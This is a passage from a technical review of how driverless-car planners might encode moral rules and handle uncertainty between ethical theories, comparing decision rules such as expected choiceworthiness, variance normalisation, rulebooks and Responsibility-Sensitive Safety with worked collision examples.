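No single numerical cost can represent lexical priority when both quantities being ranked vary continuously. Let *x* be the probability of violating a constraint and *y* the other expected harm, both ranging from 0 to 1, and suppose a cost U(*x*, *y*) ranked every pair lexically, with *x* first. For each *x*, there would be an interval between U(*x*, 0) and U(*x*, 1). Intervals for different values of *x* could not overlap, because a lower *x* always has the lower cost, whatever *y* is. Each interval would contain a rational number, so each *x* would have a different rational number. But there are uncountably many values of *x* and only countably many rational numbers, so no such U exists.

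Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a weighted sum can reproduce the lexical ranking. If the planner rounds *x* to the nearest thousandth, 1,001*x* + *y* gives exactly that ranking, since the smallest possible difference in *x* then outweighs the largest possible difference in *y*. A handwritten planner does not need a weighted sum, because it can compare *x* first and use *y* only to break ties. The difficulty arises mainly in training, where the usual methods need a single number to improve, and a very large weight on *x* can keep the network from learning from *y*.

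Reinforcement learning adds the restriction that the reward at each step normally depends only on the current situation and action. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no reward of this form can express certain tasks. A requirement of consistency can be one of them. Suppose a car will meet two kinds of emergency, regardless of how it acts in either. Society would accept a car that favours its passenger in both or the pedestrian in both, but not one that switches. Let the first emergency give reward *a* for favouring the passenger and *b* for favouring the pedestrian, and let the second give *c* and *d*. The acceptable policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the mixed ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, so each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both mixed policies must earn it too, and the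 reward cannot rule them out.

Designers can sometimes get around this by adding details to the description of the situation, such as what the car did last time, who caused the present danger, or how much risk the car has already imposed during the journey. They can also base rewards and penalties on the decision instead of the result. Barrington's example is a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training rewards the system when the patient recovers and punishes it severely when the patient dies. To train an absolute constraint, Barrington would punish the prescription every time, including when it works. For a car, that means penalising a swerve that missed the cyclist by luck, which requires an estimate of how likely the collision was.

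## Choosing when it is uncertain which theory is right

Every rule in the previous section assumes that someone has already settled on a moral theory. An engineering team may be unable to do that, and more data would not help. This problem is called *moral uncertainty*, and the cars will be on the road before anyone resolves it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows everything about the nets, she may not know whether she has to buy them, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Similarly, a team that knew the exact risks of manoeuvres A, B and C could still not know which one the car should make, because it is unsure which moral theory is right.

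The usual model gives each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory also assigns every option a *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. A decision rule combines the two. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied this model to driverless cars in 2017, and preferred weighing the theories against each other to letting programmers follow whichever one they find most plausible. Kyle Bogosian argued in the same year that designers should make machines in general uncertain about morality. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, summarise his framework as treating the theories as voters and ranking actions by a credence-weighted average of their choiceworthiness.

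### Following the favourite, or averaging

Suppose A, B and C have utilitarian scores of −0.8, −0.4 and −0.5, the negatives of their total risks in the earlier example. Suppose also that their deontological scores, based on the constraint against steering danger onto anyone, are 0, −1 and −0.2. C's deontological score is higher than B's because the passenger chose to ride in the car.

The simplest rule, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. It selects A when credence in utilitarianism is below 0.5 and B when that credence is above 0.5. It never selects C, although C is a fairly close second in both theories' rankings.

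The main alternative is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. If *p* is the credence in utilitarianism, the three manoeuvres score as follows:

- A: −0.8*p*
- B: −0.4*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = −1 + 0.6*p*
- C: −0.5*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = −0.2 − 0.3*p*

A scores highest when *p* is below 0.40, C when it is between 0.40 and 0.89, and B when it is above 0.89. A team that thought the two theories equally likely would therefore program the car to hit the barrier (C), even though neither theory ranks that option first.

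The standard objection to the favourite-theory rule is that it doesn't account for how much is at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, illustrates this with a choice between "up" and "down". Under the favourite theory, which is slightly more credible than its rival, up scores 5 and down scores 4. Under the rival, up scores 1 and down scores 4. Choosing up therefore gains one unit if the favourite is right and loses three if it is wrong, yet the rule requires choosing up.

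Following the most credible theory also makes the car's choice depend on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose credence is 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology, so the car brakes in lane. A philosopher then points out that the deontological share covers two theories, one based on fault and another on a ban on redirecting threats, with credence 0.3 in each. Both still favour braking in lane, but utilitarianism is now the single most credible theory, so the car swerves. Gustafsson would count two theories as one only if you are certain never to face a choice on which they differ. That criterion is clear, but a company with a million cars on the road could seldom be certain of this. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem because two shares of 0.3 contribute the same as one of 0.6.

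### The missing exchange rate

Multiplying the deontological scores by ten gives 0, −10 and −2. These scores represent the same theory, because the ranking and the ratios between the gaps are unchanged. However, expected choiceworthiness now selects A up to a credence of 0.87 in utilitarianism, and B only above 0.99. At a credence of 0.6, the car hits the barrier under the original scores and the two pedestrians under the multiplied ones.

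Weighing one moral theory against another raises the problem of *intertheoretic comparison*. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines someone evenly divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing who must decide whether to kill one person to save several. If the right answer were to kill only when doing so saves at least seven, it is unclear what would make the threshold seven rather than six or twelve. Gustafsson compares the difficulty to exchanging currencies. People can trade pounds for dollars without a universal currency, but they need an exchange rate, and moral theories typically do not come with one.

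Philosophers have proposed several ways to find the exchange rate between theories. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the distance between the best and worst options in each choice as equal for every theory. Andrew Sepielli objected that the rate then changes from one choice to the next, so someone following the rule can knowingly end up with a course of action that is worse than another by every theory they take seriously. Sepielli considered equating the best and worst *conceivable* options instead, but most consequentialist theories have no best conceivable option, since there could always be one more happy person. He had earlier proposed finding a set of options for which two theories agree on the ratios between the gaps, and treating those gaps as equal in size. He dropped the idea after William MacAskill pointed out that two theories can share several such sets, each implying a different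 rate. Jacob Ross suggested working backwards from firm judgements about what a morally uncertain person should do to the rate that would justify them. Tarsney finds this unsatisfying because it leaves the rate unexplained. An engineer might mind that less, but the method requires the firm judgements about cases like A, B and C that the team lacked.

Tarsney's own proposal is deliberately limited to theories that share enough content to fix an exchange rate between their values. For example, Clara is sure that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty does too. She is considering two theories, one that values only pleasure and one that values both, so she can measure everything in units of pleasure. She then counts beauty at its value on the second theory multiplied by her credence in that theory. The method fails if the value of pleasure means something different in each theory, but often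 there is no reason to think it does.

This covers much of what engineers argue about. Two utilitarians who disagree about whether a death is ten times or twice as bad as a disabling injury can average their harm scales. A moderate deontologist who minimises harm but adds a penalty *k* whenever steering gets someone hurt uses the same harm scale as a utilitarian, so their theories are also comparable. Averaging them gives expected harm plus a penalty of (1 − *p*)*k*, where *p* is the credence in utilitarianism. With *k* at 4, swerving beats braking in lane once *p* passes 0.8. A planner that is uncertain in this way drives exactly like one that is certain of a smaller penalty, so within such a family of theories, the uncertainty adds nothing beyond the choice of penalty. An absolute prohibition falls outside the family because no amount of harm equals one violation.

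In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, Jennifer Carr instead attributes the problem to assigning credences to whole theories. An engineer could be unsure directly about how bad it is to endanger the cyclist compared with failing to spare the pedestrians, and would then have a common scale from the start. This describes some people's doubts well, but it helps less with someone who is unsure about the cyclist only because they are unsure whether to believe Kant or Mill.

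MacAskill and colleagues choose the rule according to how much information the theories provide. By default they use a form of maximising expected choiceworthiness, and they depart from it when an expectation isn't well defined, for instance because a theory only ranks the options or because its scores can't be compared with those of other theories.

### Giving each theory an equal say

*Variance normalisation* is the best-known fallback for theories that have scores but no common scale. It aims to give equally credible theories equal influence by rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, then averaging them by credence. In the example, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.17 for utilitarianism and 0.43 for deontology, so the rescaling boosts the utilitarian scores. The car then brakes in lane at credences below 0.21, hits the barrier between 0.21 and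 0.76, and swerves above 0.76. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten no longer changes the result. Lockhart's method gives the same two thresholds here to two decimal places.

When the theories only rank the options, the *Borda rule* gives each option a point for every alternative it beats, subtracts a point for every alternative that beats it, and weights the points by credence in each theory. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines this rule as a way for machines to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For A, B and C, the rule does no better than My Favourite Theory. C ranks second under both theories, so it always scores zero, and either A or B scores higher unless credence in each theory is exactly 0.5, in which case all three options tie.

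Both methods have the weakness that a manoeuvre neither theory would choose can affect the result. Suppose the car could also mount the pavement and drive into a bus queue (manoeuvre D). Six people would each have a 0.5 chance of a collision and a harm of 0.8, giving D a utilitarian score of −2.4. Its deontological score is −1, the same as B's. Neither theory would choose D, but the table shows that adding it changes the choice among the other three.

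| Rule | Selects A | Selects C | Selects B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | below 0.50 | never | above 0.50 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |
| The same, deontological scores × 10 | below 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Variance normalisation | below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.76 | above 0.76 |
| Variance normalisation, with D available | below 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
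| Borda | below 0.50 | only in a tie | above 0.50 |
| Borda, with D available | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |

*(Figures are credences in utilitarianism.)*

At a credence of 0.5, the variance method has the car hit the barrier if there is no bus queue nearby and the two pedestrians if there is. D is so much worse than the other options on the utilitarian scale that it accounts for most of the variance in the utilitarian scores, so scaling those scores to a fixed variance shrinks the difference between A and C.

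A planner could delete D before comparing the others, since B is better by one theory and no worse by the other. Duplicates are harder to deal with. A planner like the one from Munich may sample several trajectories that are nearly the same manoeuvre. If it samples ten versions of the swerve and one of each other option, the credences at which the choice switches fall to 0.18 and 0.73. With ten versions of braking in lane, they rise to 0.24 and 0.79. At a credence of 0.75, the car therefore swerves in the first case and hits the barrier in the second, because of a sampling density that was presumably set for speed.

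One remedy is to calculate the variances once, over a large library of possible emergencies, and keep them fixed. Gustafsson says that MacAskill and his co-authors do something similar by spreading a probability measure over all possible options, and he considers this ad hoc. The idea seems workable for a manufacturer, but somebody has to choose which emergencies to include, and each theory's influence will depend on that choice. For example, filling the library with emergencies involving bus queues would reduce utilitarianism's influence in every emergency.

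Another approach is to treat the choice as a negotiation. In 2009 Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence given to it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Their agreement depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose the fallback is a lottery that selects B with probability *p* and A otherwise. By the utilitarian scores, C is better than this lottery when *p* is below 0.75, and by the deontological scores it is better when *p* is above 0.20. Between those figures both sides gain by settling on C, and showing this requires no exchange rate between the two sets of scores. Outside that range, no single manoeuvre is better than the lottery for both.

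### When a tiny credence decides everything

Expected choiceworthiness can also give too much weight to a theory that hardly anyone believes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one room of a burning building. The room on the right contains one collapsed person, and the room on the left has a 50% chance of containing four people. The utilitarian scores are −1 for going left and −2 for going right. Under a strict duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. Even with a credence of 0.01 in the strict duty, the expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. It would go left only if its credence in utilitarianism exceeded about 0.9999.

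An infinite penalty is worse, because if a theory assigns minus infinity to any manoeuvre that steers danger onto someone, a credence of one in a billion in that theory is enough to make the car brake in lane every time. If another theory assigns minus infinity to running people over in lane, all three manoeuvres tie, as the doctor's three drugs did. Variance normalisation does not solve this, because the variance of a list containing minus infinity is undefined.

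Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be, and propose two replacements. One averages the scores after trimming the extremes. The other takes the credence-weighted median, which they prove is not fanatical at all. With only two theories, however, the median is the score given by whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the rule gives the same result as My Favourite Theory and the car never chooses C.

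Damping large scores can also be a mistake. Szabo et al. mention the ban on torture in international law, which is meant to hold whatever the consequences, and a method that damps such a theory's scores misrepresents it. Both choices have drawbacks, but the case for damping seems strong for a car. Someone will hold almost any absolute view about whom a car may endanger, and a policy that treated every such view as binding would rarely permit any manoeuvre.

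### Gustafsson's case against avoiding comparisons

The exchange rate between theories is hard to find, and some methods do not need one. Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory for this reason, but now argues that all such methods fail.

Suppose a manufacturer is evenly split between two theories, and knows that a forthcoming paper will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. Its cars will then face a choice between going up and going down. If the paper supports the first theory, going up will score 5 by that theory and 1 by the second. If the paper supports the second theory, those scores will be reversed. Going down scores 4 by both theories in either case. Under My Favourite Theory, the manufacturer chooses going up whichever theory the paper supports, because going up scores higher by the theory it then finds more credible.

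Before the paper appears, there is a 0.6 chance that it will support the first theory if that theory is true. By that theory, the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down whatever happens is worth 4. The second theory gives the same figures by symmetry. The manufacturer's plan is therefore worse in expectation by *both* theories, and the manufacturer could have worked this out without comparing the theories. The Borda rule, Lockhart's rule and variance normalisation all lead to the same plan, because with two options and two conflicting theories they always follow the more credible theory.

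A method can avoid this problem if it rescales the theories over whole plans, viewed from the start, instead of over the options currently available. Gustafsson rejects this because choices would then depend on options that can no longer arise, and because he sees no reason to single out one moment as the start. That objection is weaker for a company that approves a complete collision policy on its release date, because the company chooses the whole plan then. It is strong again if the company revises its credences with every software update. In any case, Gustafsson's argument shows only that avoiding comparisons between theories causes problems. He still thinks the comparisons seem arbitrary, and calls reliance on them the main drawback of the otherwise compelling expected-value rule.

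### Theories that vote inside a learning agent

Most of this literature considers a single choice between fully specified options, while a car makes a long sequence of small choices. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, worked out how the rules could apply to a trained agent. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, and the difficulty is to train one policy without a common scale for comparing the theories' rewards. Their guiding idea, *proportional say*, is that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its rewards.

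In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network represents each theory and tries to maximise that theory's reward. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Every theory starts the episode with the same budget of votes.
2. At each time step, each theory votes for or against every available action, by any amount.
3. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each theory pays for the votes it cast, and one that has spent its budget has no more say until the next episode.

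Training makes the networks compete until, ideally, none can do better by voting differently. That state is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name.

*Variance voting* takes away the theories' freedom to vote tactically. For each theory *i*, a network learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the total future choiceworthiness to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, given how the agent will really behave afterwards. The last condition matters because the usual training method, Q-learning, would assume that the theory gets its way at every later step. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

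C₁ · (*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − μ₁(*s*)) / √(σ₁² + ε) + … + Cₙ · (*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) − μₙ(*s*)) / √(σₙ² + ε)

C is the credence, μ is the theory's average score over the actions available in that state, and σ² is the variance of those scores, averaged over the states the agent meets. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory's scores don't differ between actions in any state.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on trolley problems in a *gridworld*, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the basic version, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent stands on a switch, which diverts it onto one bystander. The utilitarian scores are −X for doing nothing and −1 for switching, and the deontological scores are 0 and −1. Under Nash voting, raising X did not make switching more likely. The theory with more credence always determined the action, because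 each theory used its entire voting budget on its preferred action regardless of the stakes. When the agent faced two such problems in a row on a single budget, without knowing how serious the second would be, the theories saved some votes and the stakes began to affect the choice. Under variance voting, X affected the choice even in the basic version.

A second version adds a compromise, much like manoeuvre C. The agent can push a large man onto the track (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert the trolley onto two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). Nash voting almost never chose to divert the trolley. It occasionally did so when each network was trained without information about which theory it was competing against, which suggests that tactical voting was partly why it otherwise avoided the compromise. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were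 fairly close.

The third version shows the weakness of variance voting. It gives the agent a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never took this action, but having it available made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. Calculated by hand for a single decision with five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 0.5 to 0.89. This is the same problem as in the bus queue example, but in a trained system. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

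Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 explains why fixing one of these faults tends to bring in another. With three or more options, no deterministic method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, the method never chooses the second.
- The choice between two options does not depend on which others are on the list.
- No single voter always gets their way.

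Amartya Sen later showed that adding scores to the rankings doesn't help if one voter's scores can't be compared with another's. Variance voting meets the first condition but fails the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting fails the first and meets the second. Expected choiceworthiness on a common scale satisfies all three, because the scale makes scores comparable between voters. A team that doesn't set an exchange rate therefore has to choose which condition to give up.

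The agent could technically avoid the theorem by picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and following it. Ecoffet and Lehman object that an action could be disastrous under theories with 99.9% of the credence but best under a theory with the remaining 0.1%. An agent that chooses this way often enough, as a fleet of cars would, will eventually take that action.

These experiments are far from real driving conditions. The boards are tiny, the programmers wrote every score by hand, and each result comes from a single training run. Ecoffet and Lehman also report that Nash voting was often unstable. Their technique of training the networks on many different credences at once would be useful in practice, because a designer can then change the credences without retraining. A company could adjust the balance between theories in a software update, although it would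 also be in the position of Gustafsson's manufacturer.

### Where the credences come from

All these rules take the credences as given. Martinho and colleagues instead used the share of the population that holds a theory as the credence in it, and estimated those shares from data on transport policy, not collisions. Ninety-nine Dutch car commuters each judged 16 schemes that would raise or lower vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. A statistical model sorted the respondents into groups with similar priorities. About 14% cared only about tax, 22% mainly about travel time, and 65% about all four, injuries most of all.

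Martinho and her co-authors compared a machine that averages the three groups' scores with one that assumes everybody has the same priorities. Both ranked the 16 original schemes identically, but they chose differently in 85 of 5,000 random pairs of new schemes (1.7%). In some of those pairs, the second machine chose a faster scheme with more deaths and the first chose a slower, safer one. The groups differed only in how they weighed the same four consequences, and none held anything like a constraint, so this low rate is weak evidence of how often utilitarians and deontologists would disagree about what a car should do.

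The model also sets an exchange rate between moral views without stating it. It treats each choice as a score plus random noise, and fixes the noise at the same level for everyone. A group that answers more consistently therefore gets larger scores, and influences the average more than its size warrants. Consistency in a questionnaire is an odd reason to give a moral view more weight. The number of groups also depended partly on judgement. The usual statistical criterion favoured at least four, but the researchers stopped at three to keep the groups interpretable.

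The fact that 65% of people hold a view does not make it 65% likely to be correct, so population shares are not credences. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's opinions cannot replace combining moral considerations. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure to use. These are moral decisions, and using a learned model can hide them. A later section covers how averaging people's preferences works in practice.

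### Ranking theories, and adjusting credences to the situation

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) replaces credences with a stakeholder ranking of the theories, with ties allowed. Its planner judges each action in hindsight from every outcome the action might have. An outcome is grounds for regret if it violates a theory, a different action could have avoided the violation, and the chosen action was foreseeably more likely to lead to it. The planner selects the action with the lowest probability of regret. For example, a company that spends its money on a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives has nothing to regret if the research fails, but a company that made beauty products instead does.

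This method requires no exchange rate, and it is consistent with the intuition that a reasonable gamble can turn out badly without having been wrong. But the planner minimises the *probability* of regret, so if a slight failing counts as much as a grave one, the method is insensitive to stakes in the same way as Nash voting.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep credences but adjust them to the situation. They lower the credence in utilitarianism for any action whose consequences the machine cannot predict well, because consequentialist reasoning depends on forecasts. One of their formulas multiplies this credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales all the credences for that action so that they add up to 1. With an initial credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and a reliability of 0.1, the adjusted credence is about 0.13.

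Because the adjustment differs between actions, a machine can choose an option that ranks worse under every theory. In Szabo and Modgil's example, the room on the left scores higher under both theories, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3, yet the room on the right has the higher adjusted average, by 2.61 to 2.2. They argue that this need not be a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which one group has a higher admission rate in every department of a university but a lower rate overall because more of its members apply to the departments that are hardest to enter.

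The comparison is less reassuring for a car. In the example with three manoeuvres and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, ordinary averaging selects the barrier. But if the car's forecast of what will happen to the pedestrians when it brakes in lane (A) has a reliability of only 0.1, and its other forecasts are good, the adjustment moves most of the weight for A onto the deontological score of 0. A's average improves from −0.48 to −0.10, and the car brakes in lane. Driving into the pedestrians therefore scores better the less reliably the car can predict what will happen to them. Szabo and Modgil are right that a bad forecast should carry less weight, but the planner can account for that in the harm estimate, by widening the range of outcomes it considers possible, without changing the credences.

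## Planners with explicit moral rules, tested in simulation

Since about 2017, several research groups have written moral rules into motion planners and tested them, mostly in simulation. Engineers fix the structure of these rules beforehand by forbidding some outcomes, ranking them or adding up penalties for them, rather than by weighing credences in rival theories. The structure often combines parts of both families of theory.

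### Constraints, costs and rankings

Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and colleagues published an early example in 2017. Their *model predictive controller* solves an optimisation problem covering the next few seconds, carries out the first step of the solution, then solves the problem again with new sensor data. An optimisation problem has constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and a cost, which the solution should minimise. They turned some principles into constraints, which work like deontological prohibitions, and others into costs, which work like consequentialist aims. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the controller as an example of deontology, but that description leaves out its consequentialist costs.

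When an emergency makes a constraint impossible to satisfy, engineers usually let the optimiser violate it for a very large but finite penalty, so the constraint is no longer an absolute prohibition.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described a method they used at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a *rulebook* orders the rules by priority. No outcome is off limits, so the car always has a least bad option. They recommend rules that still give guidance once the car has broken them. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has already broken the limit can't lower its score by slowing down, so they suggest scoring the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring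 the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

If every rule in a rulebook has its own rank, each has lexical priority over those below it, and the moral theory the rulebook embodies depends on which rule is at the top. If the top rule is to minimize expected harm to people, the car in the running example swerves towards the cyclist (B). Another rulebook from the same paper ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. Under that rulebook, a car that cannot stop hits the obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. In the running example, the car would brake in lane (A), because the pedestrians crossed against the light and the car would be to blame for either of the other crashes.

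A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. For example, a car might be able to pass close to an obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary to keep its distance. If the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance, neither path counts as better. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate and developers resolve the remaining ambiguities, including any moral questions the regulations leave open.

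*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller based on this idea. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes the rules in order from least to most important and keeps the violations as small as it can. The same software can also check a trajectory after a drive. The trajectory fails if the controller can find another that violates the ranked rules less. Used this way, the rulebook is a criterion of rightness in Keeling's sense, and it could be used to assess a learned policy that doesn't use the rules in its own computations.

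Hong Wang and colleagues used a lexicographic order in a model predictive controller in 2020. Geisslinger and his co-authors cite the controller as consequentialist, but it could also be called deontological, because such an order is also a standard way to encode an absolute prohibition.

Lexical rankings are also hard to optimise. The usual method solves for the most important rule, then for the next without making the first any worse, and so on. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) say in *Lexicographic Descent* that this method is prone to poor solutions because it ignores the lower rules while working on the higher ones. It might settle on passing an obstacle on the left, for instance, and then be unable to reach a better path on the right. They instead minimise one weighted sum and gradually shrink the weights on the lower rules, so that the lexical order emerges in the limit. This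 did better than the usual method in a driving case study, but they prove only that it converges to points where small changes cannot improve the top rule. A better option may exist further away, so even a planner with handwritten rules may miss the manoeuvre that its rules rank first.

### Blame instead of harm

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the company Mobileye, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* in 2017. It defines when a car is to blame for a crash and requires the car never to be. For a car following another, the safe distance is

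d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The formula assumes that the front car then brakes as hard as possible (b_max) while the rear car brakes only moderately (b_min). If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a b_min of 4 and a b_max of 8, the safe distance is about 40 metres. A rear car that comes closer must brake, and is to blame if it does not and a crash follows.

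This is a deontological design because it specifies what each road user owes the others and never adds up harms. In the running example it selects A, for much the same reason as Gerdes's duty of care. But blame alone does not rank two crashes that would both be someone else's fault, even if one would kill three people and the other would break an arm. Censi and colleagues think their fault-based rulebook fully captures the model, but it goes further by also minimising blameless collisions when options tie on blame. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, cites early evidence that relying on responsibility alone could lead cars to prioritise avoiding blame over preventing accidents.

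### Claims and moral profiles

*Ethical Valence Theory* starts from individual claims instead of totals or duties. In this proposal by Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it for the car to favour them. A *moral profile* then sets the balance between passengers and everyone else:

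- *Risk-averse altruism* protects the road user with the highest valence, unless the risk to the passengers is severe.
- *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers, unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe.

A risk counts as severe when the change in speed on impact passes a limit taken from injury research, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 for vehicle occupants in a frontal crash.

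In the worked example, a car with three occupants must hit a young pedestrian, another car or a wall. At 7.5 metres per second, the "altruist" car hits the wall and the "egoist" car hits the pedestrian. At 15 metres per second, they swap. Hitting the wall at that speed would seriously injure the passengers, which exceeds the harm to them that the altruist profile allows. The pedestrian would also be seriously injured, which exceeds the harm to the pedestrian that the egoist profile allows. A buyer who chose "altruism" from a menu might not expect the car to hit a pedestrian to protect its passengers.

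Evans and her co-authors describe the result as "a pluralist form of act consequentialism which abides by contractualist constraints". The contractualist part bans adding up different people's claims. However, the number of people still matters through the valences, because a group with more high-ranking members outranks a group with fewer. The sample ranking places children and old people above other adults, which the German ethics commission's rule against distinctions by age would forbid. Evans and her co-authors accept that such rules might leave only broad categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

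### How the Munich planner computes risk

The planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp combines more principles than any of these designs. To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts each road user's position at every tenth of a second over the next two seconds. Each prediction is a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position, and the collision probability *p* is the part of the distribution that overlaps the car's planned position.

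Two formulas produce the harm score described earlier. The first gives the change in speed of road user A in a collision with B, and the second converts it into harm:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. The constants differ between people inside vehicles and people outside them, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw crash data, crashes on the driver's side looked worse because someone always sits there. Geisslinger and his co-authors made the two sides symmetrical so that the planner would not value front-seat passengers less than drivers.

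Each person's risk *R* on a trajectory is the highest value *p* · *H* reaches at any moment. The planner does not sum these values over time because the probabilities at different moments are not independent. Two seconds close to a cyclist therefore give the same *R* as an instant at the same *p* · *H*.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. In one simulated scene, a car with no such limit overtakes a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, while a car with a limit of 10⁻⁷ stays behind it. This limit is the planner's nearest equivalent to a deontological constraint, because no saving in time or comfort can justify exceeding it when a safer trajectory exists. However, manoeuvres A, B and C would all exceed any plausible limit, so the constraint affects ordinary driving but not the choice between these manoeuvres in the emergency. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision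 making* (2023) compares automated cars with other kinds of transport to look for a suitable limit.

The risk cost of a trajectory with *n* road users is

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n) · (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ)

and its parts are as follows:

- J_B, for total risk, is the average of everyone's risk.
- J_E, for equality, is the average difference in risk over all pairs of road users.
- J_M, for worst harm, is the largest *H* on the trajectory, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
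- The last term, for responsibility, discounts the risk of anyone who helped to cause the danger. The share *r* runs from 0 to just under 1.

Geisslinger's dissertation divides the last term by *n*, a step missing from the preprint. The division removes the negative weight described earlier. For example, a person who is 40% responsible keeps 60% of their normal weight in the total-risk term.

### Does the blend follow any theory?

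The table applies these formulas to the running example, with four people, an exponent of 1 and nobody held responsible.

| Manoeuvre | Total risk (J_B) | Equality (J_E) | Worst harm (J_M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.8 |
| B: swerve towards the cyclist | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.8 |
| C: steer into the barrier | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.5 |

With weights of 1 on total risk and equality and *w* on worst harm, the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.8*w* for B and 0.375 + 0.5*w* for C. The planner switches from the cyclist (B) to the barrier (C) when *w* passes 0.25. It never brakes in lane (A), whatever the weights, because A is no better than B on any term and worse on two. These three terms therefore cannot reproduce the constraint against steering danger onto people. Adding a responsibility term can make the planner choose A, but only if the pedestrians' share of responsibility exceeds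 0.83 and *w* is fairly small.

The blend's choice also depends on how many people are present who are in no danger. When *w* is 0.1, the car swerves towards the cyclist, but if seven onlookers are added on the pavement, it hits the barrier instead. This happens because total risk and equality are averages over everyone the car has detected, so both terms shrink while worst harm stays the same. With *n* people in the scene, the switch comes at *w* = 1/*n*. Geisslinger and colleagues divided by the number of road users so that it would not affect the balance between the principles, but here the division makes the balance depend on it. Adding the onlookers would not change the ranking under any of the three principles used alone.

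The exponent γ can also affect who gets hurt, although Geisslinger chose it empirically to bring the worst-harm costs into a similar range to the others. With equal weights on all three terms, the car hits the barrier if γ is 1 and swerves towards the cyclist if γ is 12.

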